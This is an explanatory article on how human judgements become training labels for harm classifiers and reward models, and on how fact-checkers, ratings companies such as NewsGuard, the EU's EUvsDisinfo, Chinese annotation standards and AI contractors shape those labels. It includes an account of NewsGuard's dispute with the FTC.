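# How labelling organisations shape truth and harm classifiers

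## How does a human judgement become training data for a classifier or reward model?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as "hate speech" or "false claim". Engineers usually build one by collecting examples that people have already assigned to a category, called a label, and adjusting the program until its outputs match those labels, rather than by writing rules by hand. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and AI companies use them to screen what goes into and comes out of chatbots. Chatbots also depend on reward models, which score possible answers. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The labels used to train a reward model are usually comparisons, such as "answer A is better than answer B".

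The organisation in charge of labelling may be a fact-checking group, a platform, a ratings company, a government unit or an AI company. Some organisations label items themselves, while others write instructions, known as annotation guidelines, for hired annotators. The annotator can also be another model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) states that preference labels usually come from people, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

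### From a post to a label

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, documented the whole process for a set of Twitter posts that later researchers reused. They started with Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for those terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From these they randomly drew about 25,000 that contained a listed term. In one, a user asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", then the name of Washington's American football team, and added a hashtag calling for a new name.

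Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, classified each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers defined hate speech for them as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members, and warned them that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority's choice became the label.

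The football tweet was labelled hate speech, although it is a complaint about racism. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed it and stopped at the slur. The classifier's training data held only the merged label, which is the same whether the vote was two to one or unanimous. Split votes on hate speech were common. A majority of workers chose that label for 5% of the tweets, but the workers were unanimous about it for only 1.3%.

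Training then turns the labels into a model. Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method that outputs a probability for each category, and such models learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. Write *y* = 1 if a post carries the label and *y* = 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the label. The penalty for that post is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

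Training penalises confident wrong predictions heavily and confident right ones hardly at all. If 100 posts look alike to the model and 70 of them are labelled "hate speech", the average penalty is lowest when the model outputs 0.7 for all of them. The output therefore estimates how often this labelling process would call such a post hate speech. With other annotators or another definition, only 40 of the posts might have been given that label, and the same training procedure would have produced an output of 0.4.

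Majority voting also exaggerates moderate leanings among annotators. If each worker independently has a 70% chance of flagging a post, a panel of three will flag it 78% of the time, and the classifier learns the higher rate.

### From a pair of answers to a reward

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA assembled just over 40,000 preference labels. The researchers took prompts that people had typed to chatbots and collected two answers to each, from different models. More than 6,400 annotators, recruited through the labelling companies Scale AI and Translated, compared the answers.

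The guidelines include an example in which a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The second names England but gets the date and city right. Annotators should prefer the first answer, even though it has more mistakes, because the user asked who won. They record their choice on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero and a separate option for rejecting both.

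Suppose three annotators follow the guideline and give −2, −2 and −3, while two others count mistakes and both give 1. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree best and discard the other two, then average and round, so the final label is −2. If even the three closest scores are more than two points apart, they drop the pair because they assume the task was too subjective or the annotators missed something.

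The usual way to train a reward model on such pairs comes from a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If *r* is the score that the reward model gives to an answer, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one is σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

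loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

With equal scores, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the model gives it an 88% chance and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest adjustments where the model had the order wrong. Only the gap between the scores affects the loss, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the result in similar terms to the classifier's: training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the rates at which people chose each answer. Wang and colleagues trained with a variant of this loss that gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones.

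### How much do annotators agree?

Before training on labels, researchers usually check whether annotators agree with one another. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, two annotators, A and B, might each label 100 posts as toxic or not toxic in two scenarios.

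| | Balanced labels | One label dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Both say toxic | 45 | 1 |
| Only A says toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Both say not toxic | 45 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the right-hand column, each annotator calls 6 posts toxic and 94 not toxic. Chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872)/(1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. The annotators agree on 90 of the 100 posts, but on only one of the 11 that either of them flagged as toxic. Harmful and false content is often a small share of what annotators see, so readers may learn very little about the label that matters from a report of "90% agreement".

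Researchers also use kappa to compare models with people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), human annotators agreed with a model judge on 85.7% of annotations about whether an answer fitted a documented cultural norm. Kappa was 0.72, which implies that they would have agreed on about 49% by chance.

Kappa also depends on which labels are still in the data. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their dataset, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but they computed it after removing outlying scores and contested pairs. They report 0.878 for the predecessor dataset, HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, put the discarded HelpSteer2 annotations back and got 0.389. They inferred preferences from separate helpfulness ratings, so the two HelpSteer2 figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the filtering probably accounts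 for a substantial part of the gap.

### Where a viewpoint can enter

A labelling organisation's outlook can affect the finished model through which items are chosen, how the categories are defined, how individual annotators judge the items, and how the labels are merged and dated.

Researchers choose which items to label before any annotator starts work. Davidson and colleagues selected tweets by keyword, so their classifier learned mostly from posts with obvious slurs. It then classified as harmless a tweet claiming that people who are not Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States. The NVIDIA team excluded requests for medical, legal and financial advice, along with anything unsafe, so its labels give no information about how a chatbot should handle those.

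*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five decisions involved in defining hate speech: which groups qualify as targets, whether a socially dominant group qualifies, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference is required, and what consequences the speech might have. Reasonable authorities differ on these. For example, Belgian law treats language as a basis for a protected group and Dutch law does not, so two annotators who each faithfully applied one of these laws could give opposite labels to a post attacking people for the language they speak.

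Even with a fixed rule, the form of the question changes the answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments, and used 2,000 images or texts for each. Twenty people per item said whether features such as "high sugar content" were present, and the researchers counted any such feature as a violation. Another twenty saw the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. People consistently reported a feature more often than they declared a violation, although the two methods should logically match. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on the feature labels flagged too many violations and lost as much accuracy as they would if 20 to 40% of the training labels were corrupted.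 The researchers think people may give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. That is a guess about motive, but the gap remained when the researchers told the first group what the features were for.

Individual annotators also differ. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a study in which two expert content moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46. They list empathy and how much a person values free speech among the traits that earlier studies had linked to judgements of hate speech. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) point out in *CrowdWorkSheets* that crowd workers may also try to answer as they imagine the client would, because they assume that whoever wrote the task knows more about it. An annotator's employer may also affect the labels. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while Translated's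 mostly gave hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained their annotators differently, although Translated's annotators may simply have had easier prompts.

Merging labels can erase a minority view, as it did with the two dissenters over Euro 2024. Some researchers avoid this by keeping every annotator's label separately. Labels can also go out of date. Under the NVIDIA guidelines, an answer stating that Spain had won the European championship three times counted as outdated, because Spain won a fourth title in July 2024. Those labels reflect the facts at the end of that month, and any label on a claim whose truth can change is likewise tied to a date. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators do not normally record which guideline they relied on, so the link between rule and label is lost. This makes old labels harder to check.

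### Error and viewpoint

Annotators get tired, misread and click the wrong button. If such slips are random, taking the majority of several labels reduces the errors. When each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. The football tweet may have been mislabelled through such a slip, since the classifier, trained on thousands of other tweets, disagreed with the tweet's label and rated it as merely offensive.

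Collecting more labels does not correct for a view that the annotators share. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as only offensive. Labels from ten more workers in the same pool would have measured that opinion more precisely, and the classifier would have learned it more reliably. A shared view may be correct, but agreement among annotators cannot establish that.

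Labelling projects usually treat disagreement between annotators as error. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on two preference datasets, where annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They traced most of the disagreements to matters of taste, such as length and format, or to vague prompts. Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. The figures on causes are rough, because they rest on small samples and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about causes (kappa just under 0.6). The reward models in the study favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that had split the annotators as on pairs where everyone agreed. This happened even when the researchers trained them on every individual label, which in theory should push a Bradley-Terry model's prediction for a split pair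 towards 50%.

### Asking for an opinion or asking for a rule

How a judgement becomes training data depends largely on what annotators are told to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they apply someone else's rule. Descriptive labels work like survey responses and suit a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful, while prescriptive labels suit a platform that wants its content policy enforced consistently.

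To show the difference, they took 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset on which the original workers had disagreed, and gave them to three groups of 20 people in Britain. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed 73.9% of the time on average, but Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two annotators, was only 0.20. A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 93.7% and 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and did no better than the first, at 72.5% and 0.15, so the detail of the guidelines seems to have raised agreement. The reasons annotators give for their choices offer some support for this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1% of written justifications mentioned factors close to the guidelines' own criteria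 and 5.9% mentioned style, though people who must justify their choices under guidelines have good reason to cite them.

A kappa of 0.78 is evidence that annotators applied the same guidelines in the same way, but not that the guidelines are right. Detailed rules shift much of the decision from the annotators to whoever wrote the guidelines, which at least gives outsiders a text to read and dispute. Many datasets lack such a text. Röttger and colleagues could not place the Davidson dataset clearly in either category, because its definition was brief and left the annotators to guess at a writer's intent. Its labels mix the researchers' definition with the annotators' own opinions, and nobody can now tell how much of each they reflect.

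## Which organisations label content as false or harmful, and what are they for?

Organisations write labelling guidelines for different reasons. A newsroom may want to correct what a politician said, while a company that serves advertisers wants to keep brands off embarrassing websites. Either can supply a classifier's training labels, so the meaning of the positive label, the category the classifier has to detect, depends on which organisation did the labelling.

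| Kind of body | Purpose | Main funding | What it selects | Positive label | Who uses the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking newsrooms | Test public claims against evidence | Platforms, grants, donations | Doubtful claims that matter or are spreading | A verdict such as "false" on one claim | Readers, platforms, researchers |
| Ratings companies | Grade whole news outlets | Subscriptions, licences, advertising | Outlets with an audience | A low score for the outlet | Advertisers, technology companies, researchers |
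| State units | Counter foreign messaging or enforce content rules | Taxes | Messages that fit the assigned threat | The message serves an adversary or breaks a rule | Officials, journalists, researchers |
| Platforms | Enforce their own rules | Advertising | Posts that users report or software flags | A breach of the platform's rules | Mostly the platform itself |
| Advocacy groups | Protect a group or advance a cause | Donations | Content about that group or cause | Hostility towards the group | Platforms, researchers, campaigners |
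| AI companies and contractors | Make a model useful and safe enough to sell | Sales and investment | Prompts and model outputs | A policy breach, or the worse of two answers | The company's own models, and others if it releases the data |

### Fact-checking newsrooms

A fact-checker looks for evidence about a public statement and publishes an article with a verdict. Ryan's (2026) *2026 census* for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026.

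Many of these projects have signed the Code of Principles of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, set up in 2015. Signatories promise to be nonpartisan, to disclose their sources, funding and methods, and to correct errors openly, and outside assessors check whether they comply. Under the code, they must not concentrate unduly on one political side, and they must consider a claim's reach and importance when choosing what to check. Editors still decide which claims matter, and there is no common verdict scale. Certification therefore gives some assurance about procedure, but two signatories may still label the same claim differently.

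Fact-checking editors rarely spend a day checking a statement that nobody doubts, so their archives hold many false and misleading claims and comparatively few ordinary true ones. This suits readers, but a classifier trained on the archives learns from an unrepresentative sample of public speech.

Engineers get fact-checkers' verdicts mainly through ClaimReview, a system in which fact-checkers record the claim, speaker, date and rating in software-readable tags. The Duke lab gathers these tags into a free dataset, Fact-Check Insights. In June 2024 Ryan reported that it covered more than 240,000 claims and had been downloaded over 300 times in about six months. Marcin Sawiński, a researcher in Poznań, was using ClaimReview data to build an AI tool that detects false information, and others planned to test language models on the dataset.

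The lab passes on the data mostly as fact-checkers submitted it. A researcher who wants a single "false" category across hundreds of organisations has to decide whether one newsroom's "mostly false" equals another's "misleading". This is another labelling decision, often made by someone who hasn't seen the evidence behind either verdict.

### What Meta's withdrawal means for the supply of labels

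In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers to judge posts in the United States. It replaced them with notes written by users, modelled on X's Community Notes. Fact-checkers elsewhere feared that they would lose Meta's money too, and many would have struggled without it. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world total, were in Meta's programme in early 2025. In an IFCN survey published that March, almost two-thirds of respondents took part in the programme, and on average they had received about 45% of their 2024 revenue from Meta.

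Duke's count of active projects fell from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 441 at the end of 2025 and 437 in June 2026. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The lab revises old figures when it finds projects it had missed (its 2025 report gave 451 for the end of 2024), so a difference of a few means little. But a net loss of 23 after two nearly flat years looks like a real change. Fact-checkers' output also fell by 6%, from about 40,500 articles tagged with ClaimReview in the first five months of 2024 to about 38,000 in the same months of 2025.

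Meta's American decision explains only part of this. The number of projects in the United States fell from 65 to 61 in 2025, and Ryan found that the other losses were spread fairly evenly across regions. Foundations and other donors were also cutting back. The Irish project Logically Facts closed after losing revenue from both Meta and TikTok.

The totals also don't show which labellers left. The Daily Caller, a conservative publication, stopped updating its Check Your Fact site in April 2025. The Dispatch, another conservative outlet, had promised to continue without Meta's money, but it added only one piece to its fact-check section between October 2025 and June 2026. Its editor hopes to restart. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler, who wrote it, took a buyout. There are only about 60 American projects, so the loss of two conservative ones could narrow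 the range of viewpoints behind new labels more than the overall count suggests.

The mix of labelled claims may also change. Meta paid its partners to check posts circulating on its platforms but exempted politicians' own posts. American newsrooms now have less reason to investigate a viral rumour from an unknown account, so future datasets may contain a larger share of politicians' statements. This is a guess based on the incentives, and counts of projects and articles can't confirm it. Old verdicts can still be used for training, but they do little to help a classifier judge a rumour that started last week.

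### Platforms, advocacy groups and AI companies

Platforms probably produce more labels than anyone else. Their moderators judge posts against the company's own rules, and a positive label means that a post broke them, so the label's meaning changes when the rules do. In the same week that it ended American fact-checking, Meta relaxed its policy on hateful conduct and began to allow some allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. A post correctly labelled a violation in December could be permissible in January. Outsiders can seldom examine the effect on Meta's classifiers, because platforms rarely publish their moderation labels.

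Advocacy groups label content because they want less of it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a donor-funded Jewish organisation, has campaigned against antisemitism in the United States since 1913. In 2018 it presented the Online Hate Index, a classifier it developed with a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, using hand-labelled Reddit comments. Staff at such groups have the expertise to recognise coded insults that a crowd worker would miss.

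The ADL also supports the working definition of antisemitism published by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body. Several of that definition's examples concern statements about Israel. In 2021 a group of scholars issued a rival definition, the Jerusalem Declaration, under which fewer kinds of criticism of Israel count as antisemitic.

AI companies label prompts and answers to make a product that people will use and that won't embarrass the company. They write the labelling policy and usually hire other firms to find the annotators, as NVIDIA did with Scale AI and Translated. To train a filter for violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of them. A contractor's immediate task is to pass the client's quality checks. Some company labels are widely reused. Google's Perspective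 API, which scores comments for toxicity, has supplied scores to many other developers.

Some engineers hope to need fewer human labels about reliability. Semafor's *Can journalists teach AI to tell the truth?* quotes an unnamed OpenAI safety researcher who saw hand-made rankings of news sites as a step towards AI systems that could judge reliability better.

### EUvsDisinfo

Governments also label content. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, runs a public database called EUvsDisinfo. In March 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, EU leaders asked for a response to Russian disinformation, and the service created the East StratCom Task Force. The EU budget funds the unit, whose task is to expose pro-Kremlin disinformation. Its analysts therefore search for pro-Kremlin messages, record where they appeared and write a rebuttal of each.

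The database lists a message only if it gives a partial, distorted or false picture of reality and spreads a key pro-Kremlin theme. A false story that flatters the EU therefore doesn't qualify, however harmful it may be. If a story does spread such a theme, it can be listed even when every sentence is accurate, as long as the analyst finds it partial. According to a notice in the database, a listed outlet need not have links to the Kremlin or have meant to mislead anyone, and the entries are not official EU positions. Researchers have nonetheless reused the entries as training labels for disinformation classifiers, where these qualifications are easily lost.

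In 2018, three Dutch outlets took legal action after EUvsDisinfo listed articles from them. The regional newspaper *De Gelderlander*, the news site ThePostOnline and the provocative blog GeenStijl objected that an arm of the EU had labelled them as sources of disinformation. The EU removed the entries and the outlets dropped the case. In March of that year, the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to press for EUvsDisinfo's closure, but the project continued.

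The unit corrected the three bad entries, whose subjects had the means and motive to complain. An obscure website in a country with weaker courts might not have challenged a similar mistake, so the true error rate may be higher than three in a database of thousands. The corrections changed only the live database, so anyone who had already copied the data for training would have kept the withdrawn labels.

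### China's standards for annotators

China's government tells AI companies what their own annotators must flag. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of national, social and personal virtues. Developers who use human labelling must write clear labelling rules, train the annotators and check samples of their work.

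Two national standards add detail to this framework. Both were published in April 2025 and took effect that November. GB/T 45654 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, and GB/T 45674 covers the tools, rules, personnel and checks used in data annotation. The "T" means a standard is recommended, not mandatory, but a company that needs a regulator's approval for its chatbot has good reason to comply.

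Much of the approach dates from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 and that GB/T 45654 succeeded. It required annotators to take security training and pass a test before they started work. Nobody could both annotate and review on the same task, and a reviewer had to approve every safety label. The company's written rules had to cover 31 listed risks. The first group covered violations of core socialist values, including inciting the subversion of state power and damaging the country's image. Some of the other risks, such as discrimination by sex or age and the theft of trade secrets, would be familiar to American developers.

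This quality control is stricter than that of many academic datasets. It is also what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive labelling, and the rule annotators apply is state policy. Even careful annotators could label an accurate report of official misconduct as harmful if the rule treats it as damaging to the national image.

A developer can ignore the entries EUvsDisinfo publishes, whereas the Chinese rules govern labelling inside the company.

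### Ratings companies

Ratings companies label outlets instead of individual claims. This takes less work, because one judgement can cover thousands of articles, but an accurate article from a low-rated site also gets the site's label.

Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, rates outlets on a left-right scale and, separately, on factual reporting. Its money comes from advertising and supporters' payments. Its factual ratings rely heavily on IFCN signatories' findings that an outlet failed a fact check, so a researcher who uses the ratings to confirm fact-checkers' verdicts is partly comparing the fact-checkers with themselves.

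The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard in New York in 2018. It employs journalists to review each outlet. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it has rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites. It sells subscriptions to readers and licenses its data to businesses. Advertisers buy the data because software places their adverts on an average of 44,000 websites per campaign, too many for anyone to inspect. In 2019, by NewsGuard's account, the insurer GEICO was unknowingly the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, which the Kremlin controls.

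A score runs from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes nine "apolitical" criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. *Journalism and Other Truth-Seeking Disciplines* (2026) reproduces the weights for the five that concern credibility:

- not repeatedly publishing false content: 22 points
- gathering and presenting information responsibly: 18
- correcting errors effectively: 12.5
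- handling the difference between news and opinion: 12.5
- avoiding deceptive headlines: 10

These add up to 75 points, and the other 25 are for four criteria on transparency, such as disclosing who owns and finances the site. NewsGuard discloses more about its ratings than most labelling bodies do. It shows each outlet the findings before publication, prints relevant replies and explains the score criterion by criterion, so an outsider can see what it objected to.

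Researchers also use the scores. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* tracked the database as it grew from 2,375 to 12,288 sources. The average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6, mainly because NewsGuard added lower-scoring sites rather than lowering existing scores. A model trained on a recent copy therefore learns from a larger share of low-scoring outlets than one trained on an old copy, even if the raters' standards did not change. The criteria for false content and deceptive headlines were also closely correlated (0.9), so together they provide less evidence than two independent criteria would.

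### From ratings to AI training

In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, NewsGuard (2023) offered its ratings and its catalogue of false claims to companies that train generative AI. In later sales material, NewsGuard says the ratings can help fine-tune a model (train it further) so that it cites trustworthy sources and treats untrustworthy ones differently. It also says that Microsoft's Copilot, then called Bing Chat, was the first to gain access.

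It is harder to establish whether Microsoft trained its models on NewsGuard's data or only let them look it up. The Blaze's *NewsGuard sells misinformation detection tool to Microsoft, other private firms* relays a report that Microsoft bought the false-claims catalogue "to train Bing Chat". *How Microsoft Uses NewsGuard to Support its Trusted, Transparent Technology* (McCoole, 2023) says only that Microsoft "integrates" NewsGuard data into Bing Chat and other products. A chatbot can look up a rating while it composes an answer, without any change to the model. The developer could then remove NewsGuard's influence by switching off the lookup, whereas influence acquired in training would be much harder to remove.

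### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer protection law. Andrew Ferguson, then one of its commissioners, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. In December he called for an investigation and wrote that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. President Trump made him the agency's chairman in January 2025.

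On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 parts covered ratings, methods, customers, finances and communications back to 2018. The FTC's theory was that advertisers or their ad agencies had agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. An advertiser can avoid a website for its own reasons, but competitors who agree to boycott one may break antitrust law. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, counts NewsGuard's as one of 17 demands still outstanding in that investigation.

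The FTC then also set a condition on Omnicom's plan to buy Interpublic (IPG) and create the world's largest advertising agency. It agreed to the merger in June 2025 provided that the merged company would not enter agreements to steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, objected that the wording might not be enough, as did the British channel GB News and the conservative organisation CPAC. In September the FTC widened its definition of such viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and views on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

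The order does not name any ratings company, but NewsGuard's scores consist of such judgements. Under the wider definition, an assessment that a site repeatedly publishes false stories counts as a political or ideological viewpoint, regardless of the evidence for it.

NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages before it asked the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand. It sued on 6 February, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. NewsGuard argued that the FTC was punishing it for protected speech and that it could not be a serious antitrust target, because it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep adverts off unsuitable sites. Its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from those tools. To answer the charge of bias, it pointed out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative *Washington Examiner* higher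 than the liberal *Daily Beast*. It also quoted an interview in which Ferguson said costly investigations can lead companies to choose "the path of least resistance".

In a March order, Ferguson rejected the request to cancel the demand. He had to assess whether his own remarks showed a motive to retaliate, and he concluded that they expressed legitimate enforcement priorities. He added that the other recipients had not engaged in the same speech as NewsGuard, that legal costs are a normal burden of any investigation, and that NewsGuard had not shown that it had changed what it published.

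The number of recipients is a fair argument that the FTC did not single out NewsGuard. It is weaker evidence that viewpoint played no part, because the recipients included other organisations that track misinformation. One of them, the liberal watchdog Media Matters, had already won an injunction in August 2025 from a judge who found that it was likely to prove retaliation.

On 15 April, the FTC (2026) announced joint action with a group of states against alleged collusion among the largest advertising agencies. Settlements with Dentsu, WPP and Publicis imposed conditions that the FTC called materially identical to Omnicom's. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the three companies may not direct an advertiser's money based on views about accuracy or journalistic standards unless the advertiser explicitly asks. A brand can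 still choose to follow NewsGuard's ratings, but these agencies can't make them the default.

The next day the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlements had removed the need for the records. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped its demands to Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index, another ratings group. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in *A First Amendment Win* that the FTC's lawyers retreated because they expected to lose. The agency may well have had both reasons. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made matters worse by closing more of the market to it.

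Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because, according to a NewsGuard lawyer quoted by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the company had not shown irreparable harm. That reason leaves open whether the FTC retaliated. NewsGuard appealed and asked in June for a reversal, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). At the hearing on 6 October, the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) shows that the merger condition was still at issue.

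### How well do the critics' claims fit the criteria?

In June 2026, Sibarium (2026) extended the conservative case against NewsGuard to AI in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article for the Washington Free Beacon. Sibarium objected that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, and recalled that Brill had suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax.

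NewsGuard's criteria can produce a result like the first one without any special favour to Beijing. None of the five credibility criteria mentions state control, and a government newspaper can earn transparency points by disclosing its owner. Suppose one outlet fails every credibility criterion but gets all 25 points for transparency, while another gets 12.5 for its corrections and nothing else. The first outlet scores twice as high, but calling it twice as reliable would be misleading because both repeatedly publish falsehoods.

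NewsGuard invites that reading, however, by calling the totals reliability ratings. An AI developer who trains a model on only the totals will teach it to prefer the first outlet, though the totals don't show that the outlet's advantage came from disclosure. The scores for each criterion would let the developer separate honesty about ownership from accuracy. The comparison with *China Daily* and NewsGuard's comparison of Fox News with MSNBC are both weak evidence about a general political skew, because each side picked the pair that suited it. Brill's remark concerns a founder's judgement on one story, so it can't establish how analysts score thousands of sites, though it is a reasonable ground for asking.

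Critics on the left have also complained. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low NewsGuard score, sued, arguing that NewsGuard was acting for the US government. CovertAction Magazine, also left-wing, reports that the Pentagon paid $750,000 for access to the catalogue of false claims, while NewsGuard told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that it had "zero U.S. government funding". The two statements may be compatible if NewsGuard regards the payment as a past sale, but a reader would be unlikely to learn of the payment from the second. NewsGuard's newer business creates a different conflict of interest. ABC 17 News reports that it is launching an AI news product with publishers including *The Atlantic*, who will earn a share of the subscriptions they help to sell. NewsGuard will therefore have commercial partners among the kind of outlets it grades.

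A federal judge dismissed the Consortium News case in March 2025, finding too little to suggest that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions and holding that the disputed statements were opinion. NewsGuard cites the ruling as a victory, and American law does strongly protect opinion. But NewsGuard offers the same ratings to AI companies as "trust data".

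## How often do fact-checkers reach the same verdict?

Engineers who combine the archives of several fact-checkers assume that one organisation's "false" means much the same as another's. Researchers have tested this by finding claims that two organisations both checked and comparing the ratings. Their headline results range from almost complete agreement to "little agreement", mainly because they counted agreement differently. Two fact-checkers seldom reach opposite conclusions about the same claim, but they give it different ratings roughly a third of the time.

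### Finding a claim that two organisations checked

The largest comparison covers Snopes, which investigates internet rumours, and PolitiFact, which concentrates on politicians and rates statements on six levels from "true" to "pants on fire". Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles published between January 2016 and August 2022. They used software to pair short claim summaries from each site and score each pair from 0 to 1 by the words they shared, with rare words counting for more. A score of 0.5 or higher counted as a match. Of the Snopes claims, 749 (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact.

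The researchers chose that threshold because it best reproduced matches that people had made by hand for an earlier study. That study, Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, which gave misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". According to an appendix by Lee and colleagues, *Matching claims* (2023), Lim's study covered 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the *Post* about the 2016 presidential candidates. Two raters found 77 statements that both outlets had checked. The matching articles make up 154 of the 1,503, or about one in ten.

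In this test, a quarter of the software's matches were wrong, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. These errors largely offset each other, so the true overlap between Snopes and PolitiFact is probably still about 7%.

Lee and colleagues also looked at two smaller organisations in *Matching claims for the four fact checkers* (2023). PolitiFact had covered 9.6% of the American claims checked by Logically, a company that combined human checkers with AI. Fewer than 1% of the Australian Associated Press's claims matched any at the American sites, so its verdicts can rarely be compared with theirs. The comparisons of published verdicts below all concern American outlets.

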